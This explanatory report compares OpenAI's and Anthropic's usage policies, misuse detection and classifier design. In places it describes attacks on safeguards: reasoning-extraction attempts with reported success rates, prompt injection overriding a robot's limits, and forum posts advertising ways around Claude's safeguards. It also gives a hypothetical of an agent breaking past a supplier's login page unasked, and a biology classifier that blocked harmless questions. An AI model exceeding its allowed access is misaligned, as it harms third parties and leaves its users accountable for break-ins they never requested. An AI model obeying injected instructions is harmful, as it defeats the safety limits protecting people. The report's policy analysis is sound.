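The 2025 policy banned automating "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI has since changed "decisions" to "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The sensitive areas include housing, credit, migration and critical infrastructure.

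The change matters because of agents. Suppose a landlord's rule is that any tenant 30 days late with the rent gets an eviction notice, and an agent files the notices. Under the old wording, the landlord could argue that a human had made the decision and the agent only filed the notice. Filing the notice is now clearly an action that needs review. But the policy doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so someone who approves 200 notices in ten minutes has arguably reviewed them. For its own agents, OpenAI makes users responsible for suitable oversight and for any payments the agents make on their behalf.

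#### Training other models

OpenAI's policy bars anyone from using its models or their outputs to help train a model meant as an alternative to its own. Customers may not copy answers into a training set, and they also may not use the models to write training tasks, score another model's answers or select which data to keep. A data company that does this work for a rival laboratory breaks the rule even if it trains nothing itself. Customers may still use the models for research, benchmarking and product development.

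OpenAI's stated reason is that a model trained on its outputs can gain capabilities without the safeguards that came with them. That is a real risk, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competition, even from rivals with excellent safeguards. The word "substitutes" also makes it unclear whether some ordinary projects are allowed. For example, a shop might use GPT to label its customer emails, then train a small model on the labels so that it can stop paying OpenAI. The small model is a substitute in one sense, though it threatens no one.

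The policy separately forbids attempts to extract a model's protected reasoning, the working it produces before it answers. OpenAI also has a technical safeguard against these attempts. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that the average success rate of such attacks in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI published those results on the day the new policy took effect.

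#### Where approval has returned

OpenAI has brought back approval for a few kinds of customer. It may grant a partner an exception to some of the rules after considering who the partner is, what it plans to do, which safeguards it has and how it will show compliance. National security and law enforcement uses also need approval. Since December 2025, the company has reviewed apps before listing them inside ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025).

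The newest requirement covers intermediaries that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. 东方财富网's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a Chinese news brief, identifies these as model routers and AI gateways, which pass customers' requests to models from various companies. They need approval before providing access, and approved partners must match OpenAI's standards for safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement with the company. Without this help, OpenAI might see requests from thousands of unknown users arriving through one account.

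According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), an application that only uses a model to run its own features needs no approval, although it must follow all the other rules. Such applications could be hard to distinguish from those that provide direct model access. A recipe app is clearly exempt, but a chat app that lets users pick a model and type whatever they like differs from a router mostly in appearance. OpenAI's reviewers worried about similar products in 2020.

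### The clause on licensed advice

In October 2025 OpenAI banned the "provision of tailored advice" in fields where advisers need a licence, including law and medicine, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The clause did not specify who was providing the advice, so a tenant who asks ChatGPT whether the landlord can keep a deposit may be breaking the rule, because ChatGPT's answer is arguably tailored legal advice.

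Many people concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that some lawyers celebrated the supposed ban, but that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI debunks 'ban' on ChatGPT health and legal advice*, Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied that this was "not a new change to our terms" and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

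Singhal was largely right. The February 2023 policy had already banned "offering tailored legal advice without a qualified person reviewing the information", and it had a similar rule for finance. Its health rule was stricter than the 2025 one because it banned telling someone that they did or did not have a certain condition. But the word "offering" suggests a person or business that serves others, an implication the 2025 wording dropped.

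The ambiguity could have legal consequences even if ChatGPT answered as before. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, thought OpenAI meant to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, suggested that OpenAI could countersue a user who accused it of malpractice by arguing that the user had violated its terms. He doubted that shifting liability would be enough to protect OpenAI, and thought people representing themselves in court would suffer most.

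The 2026 wording resolves most of this. OpenAI now bans "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, again unless a professional is appropriately involved. This rule clearly covers a company that sells an AI divorce lawyer, but not the tenant. OpenAI also forbids stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. The summary in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) leaves out the new wording, which is odd given the public confusion.

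"Appropriate involvement" is still vague, since it could mean that a lawyer checks every answer or that one approved the system's instructions a year ago. The rule also restricts OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI itself. ChatGPT can answer the tenant without a lawyer, while a developer who builds a tenancy adviser on the same model needs one. The tenant may get the same answer from both, though OpenAI could reasonably reply that people trust a specialised legal product more than a general chatbot.

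### What developers must do and what OpenAI can see

OpenAI's service terms make developers responsible for ensuring that the end users of their applications follow OpenAI's documentation, but let developers choose many of the ways to do this. This fits the October 2022 changelog entry, in which OpenAI described its new method as "outcomes-based".

The main tool for this is the Moderation endpoint, which OpenAI introduced in August 2022. A developer's program sends it text, and a classifier returns labels for categories such as hate, violence or self-harm. The program then decides whether to show the text, block it or pass it to a person. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* announced that the endpoint would be free for content generated through its API. The endpoint classifies content, so it is much less useful against prohibited activities such as fraud.

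OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends that developers test the model on the range of inputs their customers are likely to send. The service terms give business customers a financial incentive to use OpenAI's filters. OpenAI promises to cover certain copyright and other intellectual property claims against these customers, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. The promise does not cover other kinds of harm.

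OpenAI runs its own checks in addition to the developer's, and its *Safety checks* explains how they work for GPT-5. OpenAI classifies requests by risk, and if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, the organisation receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. As with Google, a few users can cause everyone else to lose access to the application. End-user IDs can help because they let OpenAI see whether the dangerous requests came from one person or many.

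OpenAI sees the text that passes through its API and the account that pays for it, but not necessarily the product that uses it. A request for a bedtime story, for example, doesn't prove that the user is five years old or that a toy will speak the answer. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the Singapore company behind an AI teddy bear called Kumma. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that the suspension followed PIRG's finding that the bear explained how to find and light matches and discussed sex in detail. OpenAI's classifiers may have flagged some of these conversations before PIRG reported them.

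According to Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI had no direct relationship with a second toymaker, Alilo, had seen no API traffic from its domain, and was investigating whether it was using OpenAI's models at all. OpenAI could see the same thing if a toymaker bought access through a reseller. The 2026 rule on intermediaries should help in such cases, provided the reseller applies for approval and knows its own customers.

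### Policies for downloadable models

The provider of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, loses even this partial view. It has no prompts to classify or accounts to suspend, and it can't recall copies if it later discovers a dangerous use. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its services, and a copy running on a stranger's computer is not obviously a service, so the provider has to rely on the licence. Henderson and Lemley's doubts about copyright in weights therefore matter here, particularly when someone gets a copy from a third party and never accepts the licence.

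OpenAI has dealt with the risk of misuse since GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, which it released in stages. It later wrote that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights. Staged release works less well for weights than for a hosted product, because published weights cannot be recalled. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-3 through an API instead.

Providers of open models can still give honest developers better tools. OpenAI has published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can use with gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies content. A school could run its chatbot and this safeguard on its own computers, without sending pupils' messages to OpenAI. But someone who wants to cause harm will leave the safeguard out. The Center for American Progress raised a similar problem with Meta's Llama 2, whose acceptable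 use policy came with few details of how Meta would enforce it.

### The case for stronger duties on developers

The Center for American Progress argued in early 2024 that providers had put some safeguards on their own chatbots but required almost none from developers, although most use would probably come through developers' applications. It wanted moderation to be on by default, and any developer who wanted to turn it off to justify this in writing. It also proposed that providers keep prompts and outputs for an agreed period to investigate abuse, and that every application let users report problems directly to the model's provider, since a developer breaking the rules has little reason to forward complaints about itself.

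Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models with a required content filter. This was the best evidence that requiring a filter was practical, because it showed that such a service could still be sold.

Privacy is a serious objection. A clinic or law firm may have good reasons not to let a provider keep its clients' messages, and the think tank itself acknowledged that companies sometimes avoid monitoring for this reason. Compulsory filters would also produce more false positives in legitimate products, such as a crime novelist's editing tool or a charity's service for abuse survivors. The justification procedure would help these developers, but it would require OpenAI to review applications again.

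Prior approval also gives a provider power over its competitors. Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store, and the think tank noted that this has caused major competition concerns. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the same people many of its developers want to reach, so a developer with a rival product might not trust OpenAI to judge it fairly.

These objections are strongest against full review and long data retention, and much weaker against asking a new developer what the product is and whether children will use it, as Anthropic did in PIRG's test. A toymaker could lie, but an honest answer would take perhaps a minute and give OpenAI the information it needs to apply stricter checks from the first day.

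## Anthropic: how newly observed misuse becomes a rule

Asking new developers what they plan to build, as Anthropic did in PIRG's test, reveals only the plans they know of and are willing to admit. To find other misuse, Anthropic studies how people use Claude once they have access. It revises its usage policy about once a year, partly in response to what it finds. It also makes changes in response to customers' complaints and new model abilities, so not every new clause is a response to misuse.

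### Where the evidence comes from

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the team that identifies these trends. The same team writes the usage policy, advises on training, tests models before release and investigates misuse afterwards, so the people who draft a rule can talk directly to the colleagues who saw the problem.

#### Topics and summaries

One of the team's tools, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2024 under the name Clio, groups conversations by topic so that staff can study usage. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out details that could identify the user. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a short description, which staff see instead of the conversations. The tool hides very small groups, since a description of three people's conversations might reveal who they are.

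This method is good at finding misuse that nobody has thought to look for. If thousands of people start asking for fake doctors' notes, the tool should produce a group with roughly that title, even if Anthropic has no classifier for it. The method is much worse at finding rare misuse because it hides small groups. This protects a few people discussing an unusual illness, but it could also hide a few who want to grow a dangerous virus.

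Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to detect misuse that is visible only across many requests. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together. Suppose an account asks for 300 short news articles over a month. One is about a school fair and another about roadworks, and a classifier that reads each request separately finds nothing wrong. Together, the summaries might show that the articles are for twelve local newspapers with invented reporters, and that all twelve praise the same mayor.

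Anthropic uses this technique to look for hacking and to monitor Claude's computer use feature, which lets the model operate a computer for the user. Its main weakness is lost detail. If the first summary leaves out the invented reporter's name, the model can't later detect that the same name appears in six papers.

#### Investigations and outside experts

The team's threat intelligence staff study the most severe misuse, including cases that the automated systems may have missed. They compare an account's activity with typical usage to find signs of misuse, such as a sudden spike. They also check Anthropic's internal data against industry reports and public code repositories, and they watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. A forum post that advertises a way around Claude's safeguards could lead them to accounts that no internal tool had flagged.

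Anthropic can test for problems before misuse happens. In what it calls policy vulnerability testing, outside experts in fields such as terrorism, child safety and mental health name the problems that worry them. Testers then give the model difficult prompts on those subjects and compare its answers with the policy. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner to Claude.ai that directed people with election questions to authoritative sources such as TurboVote.

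Experts in preventing harm may pay less attention to the harm caused by unnecessary refusals. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it was working on a broader review of how its models handle freedom of expression. Its partners included The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The think tank seems more likely than a terrorism specialist to notice when a model refuses unnecessarily.

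A discovery often leads to a new safeguard but no new rule, as with the election banner. While testing computer use before its launch, Anthropic found that the feature could help people produce and distribute spam. It already banned spam, so it built new detection methods and added the option to turn off the feature for suspicious accounts. A new rule is more useful when the existing rules don't cover the conduct, or cover it so vaguely that an honest customer can't tell what to avoid.

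### Five kinds of harm and no score

When Anthropic writes rules and decides how to enforce them, it considers physical, psychological, economic, and societal harm, as well as harm to individual autonomy. It also considers how likely the misuse is and how many people it could affect. The company describes this framework as "a structured lens" rather than a formal grading system.

Two cases show why harm would be difficult to score. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes both a network of fake dating apps that defrauded users and surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. The apps cause economic and psychological harm. The surveillance mainly harms autonomy and society, and it may lead to physical harm if police arrest someone. To rank the two by score, Anthropic would have to decide how much financial loss is equivalent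 to a dissident's arrest. Any answer would be arbitrary, and a score calculated to one decimal place would make it seem more precise than it is.

Without a score, outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic treated two similar problems alike, and commercial pressure can influence an unwritten judgement more easily than a published formula. As a middle course, Anthropic could publish its reasoning for a few difficult decisions, including some in which it decided against a rule.

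### The rules on breaking into computers

In June 2024 Anthropic's policy had only two clauses specifically on hacking, both in a section on privacy and identity. One banned gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, and the other banned violating the "security, integrity, or availability" of a network or device. The section on fraud covered malware, but only where it could cause "direct financial or psychological harm". A program that secretly copied a ministry's files would have fitted that description poorly, though the two hacking clauses covered it.

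Until then, Anthropic had sold Claude mostly as a model that answers questions. Over the following year it released a computer use feature and the coding agent Claude Code, and other companies built coding agents on its models. An agent can test a stolen password on one site after another without further instructions, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a new section of the policy for such conduct. *Usage policy update* (2025) named the risks as "scaled abuse, malware creation, and cyber attacks" and cited the company's first threat report, from March 2025. The evidence clearly influenced the decision to have a section, but its influence on the wording is harder to judge because the announcement did not match particular cases to particular clauses.

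According to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, the section headed "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems" banned finding or exploiting security weaknesses, making or spreading malware, and developing tools for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Anthropic said it would still support authorised security work and published a help article with examples of what agents may not do.

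The 2026 heading adds the words "Without Authorization", which makes most of the section depend on whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic now lists eight bans, including bans on automated tools for attacking many systems at once and on remote access tools that hide below a computer's normal security, for example in firmware, the software built into hardware. The section permits research on systems the user owns and research within a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

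These wide-ranging bans fit an argument in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Anthropic wrote that the risk from AI is greater across an attack as a whole than in the development of exploits, the code that takes advantage of a security weakness, which many commentators focus on. With AI, attackers can work faster, on more targets and with fewer people. A ban on malware alone would miss much of this activity, since intruders can do a lot of damage with a stolen password and the tools already on the victim's computer.

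Another clause makes users responsible for what their agents do through browsers, tools and connected systems. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, nobody can excuse a violation by saying the agent did it by itself. If a developer tells an agent to fetch price data and the agent gets past a supplier's login page to reach it, the developer is responsible for the break-in despite never having asked for it. The rule gives developers a good reason to limit an agent's permissions in advance, though it is hard on a beginner who didn't know the agent could do that.

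### Fake outlets and fake crowds

The link between evidence and text is easier to follow for deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's September 2026 report described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four weeks later, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explained that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company responded with a section called "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", which took effect five weeks later.

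Anthropic's rules already prohibited all of this. Anthropic said that the bans had been scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and that the new section gathers them and applies to both political and commercial deception. For example, the same clause now prohibits a hotel chain from inventing satisfied guests and a government ministry from inventing satisfied citizens.

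Some of the wording is more specific than anything in the 2024 text. Anthropic forbids manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers by filling them with content that misrepresents its origin. A hotel chain, for example, might set up a dozen seemingly independent travel blogs that call its hotels the best in Lisbon. A chatbot that searches the web would then find twelve sources in agreement and repeat the recommendation. The section also covers businesses that build or sell tools for such campaigns, even if they never publish fake posts themselves.

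After the merger, the disinformation section still has its own ban on fake personas, which exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. The new section's ban has no such exemption, but a labelled parody account should be safe because that ban applies to personas meant to mislead.

### Political content since 2024

Anthropic has mostly loosened its rules on honest political work. In June 2024 it banned promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", as well as lobbying. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) described the ban as a clearer definition of activities the company had always prohibited. Read literally, the rule covered a resident's request for help with a letter asking the council for a pedestrian crossing, since the letter would promote an issue.

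Anthropic later explained that it had thought a broad ban suitable while the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown. Users told it that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025, it prohibited only uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved voter and campaign targeting. The section was then called "Do Not Compromise Elections or Democratic Processes", according to ConductAtlas (2026).

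The November 2026 version has a new heading, "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes", and no longer includes the targeting clause. That clause banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as Rijo reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). The table shows how each of the three versions would have treated four uses of Claude.

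| Use of Claude | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest leaflet for a council candidate | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Letter urging a legislator to support a bill | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Campaign letters tailored to each voter's personal data | Banned | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fake local newspaper that praises a candidate | Banned | Banned | Banned |

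The 2025 change is easy to defend because honest persuasion is an ordinary part of democracy, and a blanket ban was probably hardest on small campaigns that couldn't pay for writers. OpenAI still bans political campaigning, so the candidate with the leaflet would now have to choose a provider that allows campaign material.

Dropping the targeting clause is more debatable. Campaigns have sent different letters to different groups for decades, and a letter about school buses to parents of schoolchildren harms nobody. But a campaign can now use a model to write a separate letter to each of 50,000 voters, and might emphasise lower taxes to one neighbour and better roads to another. Each letter could be accurate, yet neither voter would see how the two promises fit together. Anthropic's remaining rules would prohibit this only if a letter were misleading, or if the campaign had obtained voters'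 data improperly or tracked their online activity without consent.

The current section focuses on deception and disruption. It bans mass messages to voters that hide their artificial origin, content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or election authority, false information about voting, interference with vote counting, and using deceit or intimidation to keep people from voting. The new text took effect nine days after the US midterm elections of 3 November, so the targeting ban was still in force during that campaign.

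### The policy in force since 12 November 2026

The policy now has 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to every user and purpose. They include rules on weapons, child safety, privacy, fraud, and abuse of Anthropic's platform. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic bans all sexually explicit content. The weapons section also covers targeting software and the mounting of weapons on drones.

Anthropic also widened the rules on surveillance and policing. The ban on tracking people without their consent now expressly covers analyzing data collected earlier. It therefore applies equally to an employer who searches last year's chat logs to follow one worker's contacts and one who watches them live. In 2024 Anthropic banned using Claude to make decisions such as those on parole and sentencing. It now also bans using Claude to suggest whom to investigate, arrest or charge. The company may agree to different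 restrictions in contracts with some government customers.

According to Cornelißen, the clause that attracted the most headlines forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Anthropic's models. Cornelißen considers it the least important change for businesses and expects it to affect only extreme cases. That seems right, since swearing at Claude in a moment of frustration is neither sustained nor cruel enough to qualify.

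#### High-risk advice and decisions

Anthropic allows high-risk recommendations under two conditions. First, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone relies on it or carries it out. If the law requires a licence for the work, the reviewer must have one. Second, the person the recommendation affects must be told that AI was involved.

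These conditions apply in 11 areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. The older lists were shorter but vaguer. In 2024 the finance entry covered anything "related to financial decisions", which could have included a household budgeting app. It now covers personal recommendations on specific investments and advice on a person's own taxes. Credit now has its own entry.

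Journalism is no longer on the list. Under the 2024 rules, a newspaper that automatically generated and published match reports had to disclose its use of AI and have a qualified person review the reports. This policy no longer requires either, though the bans on misleading content still apply. Rijo notes that the 2025 version still treated such content as high-risk.

The exclusions exempt a lot of ordinary work from these requirements. An app can give general information without review, such as what the law says about deposits, but it needs a lawyer's review if it tells a particular tenant what to do. The requirements also don't apply to internal research and drafts, provided they are not the final recommendation, or to helping someone understand a diagnosis that a doctor has already given them.

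Another exclusion covers fixed rules that leave the model no judgement about the individual. In the earlier example, a landlord's agent sends an eviction notice to every tenant whose rent is 30 days late. Starting an eviction is on Anthropic's housing list, but the agent only applies a fixed rule, so the landlord could argue that nobody has to review the notices. OpenAI's wording on "high-stakes actions" would require a review. Anthropic's exclusion makes some sense, because a person chose the 30-day limit and the model only counts the days. But a fixed rule can still produce a bad result, for instance if the bank lost a tenant's payment, and a human reviewer might notice the error.

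Some favourable decisions need no human review where the law permits. An insurer can let Claude approve a claim for €2,000 and pay it in full. If Claude recommends paying only €1,500, a person has to review the decision, because Anthropic does not count a partial approval as wholly favourable. Reviewers can therefore spend their time on the people who stand to lose something. Refusals also take more work than approvals, which helps honest claimants but perhaps also fraudulent ones.

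#### Machines that act physically

New requirements apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone. They cover vehicles and robots that move among people, machines that can crush or strike, dangerous energy or materials, devices that act on the body, safety systems such as fire alarms, and industrial processes.

If a bakery connects Claude to a robotic arm that lifts trays out of an oven, a qualified person must be able to watch the arm and stop it at any time. The arm must also stop, or hold a safe position, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The arm's limits on speed, force and reach must be in the equipment or in a separate controller that the model's output cannot change. This last condition is probably the most valuable, because the model might misapply a speed limit that existed only in its instructions, or an attacker might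 use prompt injection to override it.

Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and the worst result is discomfort or inconvenience, so a family can let Claude set the thermostat. Equipment that only monitors is also exempt, as are plans or commands that a qualified person reviews before a machine carries them out. Anthropic did not list hardware among the areas where it had seen new patterns of misuse, so these rules seem to be preventive. The company may have to revise them as more customers connect Claude to real machines.

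#### How much of this is new

Anthropic says that most of the 2026 changes clarify existing rules. That is accurate for deceptive campaigns and for many of the definitions in the high-risk areas. It is less accurate for hardware, journalism and voter targeting, where the new text changes what customers must or may do. Even a clarification can have practical effects. Cornelißen observes that once a rule is explicit, a customer or a company's own lawyers can hold a product team to it.

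Anthropic has also lowered its standard for enforcement. In 2025 it reserved the right to act if it learned that someone had violated the policy. Now it needs only to "suspect that you may have violated" it, Rijo reported. It also added warnings and limits to its list of penalties. Suspicion is a realistic standard when the evidence is a pattern, because 300 summaries of odd news articles rarely prove who owns the newspapers. But it also makes innocent customers more likely to lose access, so the milder penalties and a way to appeal matter.

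### What the evidence leaves out

Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. A propaganda office might write its articles with Claude, make photographs of people who don't exist with another company's model, and plan the campaign on an open-weight model that it runs itself. Each company would see only what its own model was used for, and neither would see the planning. Sharing information between companies helps, and Anthropic says it shared what it learned with industry partners and authorities where appropriate.

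The company also chooses which cases to publish. It says those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Influence operations take up 40 pages and scams and fraud only four, although far more people presumably use chatbots for scams than for state propaganda. A safety budget divided in the same proportions would put very little toward the misuse that ordinary people are most likely to meet.

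Commercial interest could also affect the selection. One chapter is about illicit distillation, the use of a model's outputs to train another model without permission. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities. Anthropic has good reason to investigate this, but it is the victim, the investigator and a competitor of the accused, so independent confirmation would be particularly useful.

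The report also states that, except for one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. This could mean that those models' safeguards work well, but it could also mean that attackers had less access to the models, preferred cheaper ones, or avoided detection.

#### How common misuse is

Companies rarely publish figures on how common misuse is, but Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives some from a study of 250,000 conversations in a single week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Requests that violated the election rules made up about 0.002 percent.

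In a sample of 250,000 conversations, 0.002 percent is five. A similar sample could easily have contained two or eight by chance, so the figure supports calling election misuse "very rare" but is too imprecise to show whether it is rising or falling. Even at that rate, 100 million conversations would contain 2,000 violations.

A more basic limitation is that the figure covers only the consumer app, whereas someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts might well use the API. If the analysis treated each conversation separately, it would probably also have missed the 300 articles about school fairs and roadworks, which are suspicious only when seen together. Five violating conversations may therefore be an accurate count of crude requests but a poor measure of organised campaigns.

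#### Evidence from other sources

Google and OpenAI also publish threat reports, with similar gaps. For example, OpenAI's count of disrupted networks could rise because misuse grew or because detection improved, and it excludes networks that investigators missed.

*Generative AI Misuse*, a 2024 paper by Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used media reports instead of one company's logs. It classified about 200 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Faking a person's likeness and falsifying evidence were among the most common tactics, and most cases required little technical skill. Anthropic's report describes very different misuse, by state-sponsored groups and spyware vendors.

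Both accounts are probably accurate for the cases they cover. Journalists notice a fake video of a celebrity because the public sees it, while a well-written phishing email may never reach a newsroom, and its victim may not suspect AI. Anthropic's investigators can see the drafting of that email but not what happens after someone sends it. The DeepMind cases also predate the wide use of coding agents, so they are a poor guide to what people do with AI now. A company deciding which rules it needs has to use both kinds of evidence, though neither gives a reliable rate of misuse.

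### Detection and users' privacy

The methods that protect privacy best are the least useful for stopping a particular person. A topic group can show that many people want fake doctors' notes, but Anthropic has to connect that pattern to an account before it can suspend anyone. Hierarchical summaries come closer to this because they describe what one account has done. An investigation may also require someone to read the conversations themselves, which leaves the user little privacy from Anthropic even if the suspicion was wrong.

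People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and some will stop if they think a stranger may read their conversations. Others do legitimate work that looks suspicious. A journalist who asks Claude to analyse a spyware company's brochures may get much the same summaries as a customer of that company. If Anthropic mistakenly investigates the journalist and passes information to the authorities, it could expose the journalist's sources.

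Under Anthropic's surveillance rules, users may not track people through their communications without consent, even in stored data, but they may analyse data with the person's agreement, for example to detect fraud on a bank account. Anthropic's own monitoring rests on a similar agreement, because its users accept terms that include the usage policy. This consent is fairly weak, as few people read such terms closely.

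Examining accounts can also protect people who never accepted any terms. The dissidents in the September report had no say in whether somebody used Claude to build a system to watch them, and they might never have found out. If Anthropic had refused to examine any account, it would have put the privacy of the people building that system ahead of the dissidents' interests.

This makes a strong case for some monitoring, but not for reading conversations freely. Anthropic can start with topic groups and automated summaries, then open individual conversations only when it has a specific reason. The most useful measure of whether it has the balance right would be the share of investigated accounts that belonged to innocent people. If investigators cleared nine of every ten accounts they read, the threshold for opening a conversation would be too low for most kinds of misuse, though perhaps not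 for a suspected biological weapon.

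## Automated classifiers: enforcing a policy across very many messages

Investigators can read only a tiny share of what people type into a chatbot, even where privacy allows it, so providers leave most of the checking to classifiers, which score messages automatically. Anthropic says its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. At that volume even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes, so providers need ways to limit the harm those mistakes do to ordinary users.

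### From a written rule to a score

A provider that bans fraud might want a classifier that catches requests for fake messages from banks. A one-line ban is too vague for this, so someone has to define the violation, perhaps as a request for a message that pretends to come from a bank in order to obtain money or passwords. They also have to decide how to treat similar requests. A user who pastes in a suspicious text and asks whether it is a scam breaks no rule, and neither does a novelist whose character receives one. A bank employee who wants ten sample scams for staff training is a harder case, because a criminal could make the same request and send out the results.

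The provider then needs examples of violations and of permitted messages. People can label real messages, which show how users write, but violations are rare and labellers disagree about borderline cases. A model can also generate thousands of examples from the written definition. These cost little to produce and can include misuse that nobody has tried yet. However, they may be tidier than real messages, and they will repeat any mistake in the definition.

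Training adjusts the classifier until it gives high scores to violations and low scores to permitted messages. A provider can also skip this training and instruct a general model to apply the written rule. Anthropic uses both methods. An instructed model is quicker to change because staff only have to edit the rule, but a specially trained classifier can be smaller and cheaper to run.

Finally, the provider chooses a threshold, the score above which the system treats a message as a violation. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted messages. The right threshold depends on the rule. Missing a fake bank message might cost someone their savings, but missing a request for help with a biological weapon could lead to thousands of deaths, so a provider should accept far more false positives when screening for weapon requests.

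Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberately broad classifier. When the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic called this extra blocking a safety margin and said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

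In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, made new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked it again. In Anthropic's tests this reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 percent. A higher threshold alone would also have let more dangerous requests through, so the better rules and examples probably account for much of the reduction. However, Anthropic gave no comparable figure for dangerous requests, reporting only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on them.

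Answers are harder to check than prompts because most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. The classifier has to check the answer before it is complete and be able to stop the model mid-sentence.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider handles 1 billion messages and 1 in 10,000 breaks a rule, so there are 100,000 violations and 999,900,000 permitted messages. The provider's classifier catches 95 percent of violations (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of permitted messages (its false positive rate).

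The classifier catches 95,000 violations but also flags 999,900 permitted messages. Its precision is therefore 95,000 / (95,000 + 999,900), or about 9 percent. Roughly ten of every eleven flags are mistakes, even though the classifier classifies more than 99.8 percent of all messages correctly. Permitted messages outnumber violations by 9,999 to 1, so a tiny error rate among them produces more false flags than there are violations.

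Launch tests that use fixed sets of prompts, as some of Google's do, can hide this problem. In a test with 1,000 violations and 1,000 permitted messages, the same classifier would flag about 950 violations and one permitted message, so its precision would appear to be 99.9 percent.

A second check on the flagged messages helps a great deal. Suppose it also has 95 percent recall, with a false positive rate of 1 percent.

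| Stage | Violations | Permitted messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100,000 | 999,900,000 | |
| Flagged by the initial check | 95,000 | 999,900 | about 9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 90,250 | 9,999 | about 90% |

The second check misses 4,750 violations that the initial check caught, so the system catches about 90 percent of all violations. But it also clears nearly a million permitted messages that the initial check flagged. The provider can use a slow, expensive model for the second check because only about one message in 900 reaches it. If human reviewers spent 30 seconds on each flag, they would need over 9,000 hours with the initial check alone and about 835 hours with both checks.

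The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, both among permitted messages and among violations. This is rarely quite true. A nurse's question about fatal doses that fools one classifier will probably fool a similar one too. If the second check wrongly kept 20 percent of the permitted messages it received instead of 1 percent, almost 200,000 of them would remain and precision would be only about 31 percent. Dependence can help with violations, because the initial check probably catches the most obvious ones, and the second might keep more than 95 percent of those.

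Precision also falls as violations become rarer. If only one message in a million broke the rule, the two checks together would have a precision of about 8 percent. This is a serious problem for rules on biological weapons, where real attempts are presumably very rare.

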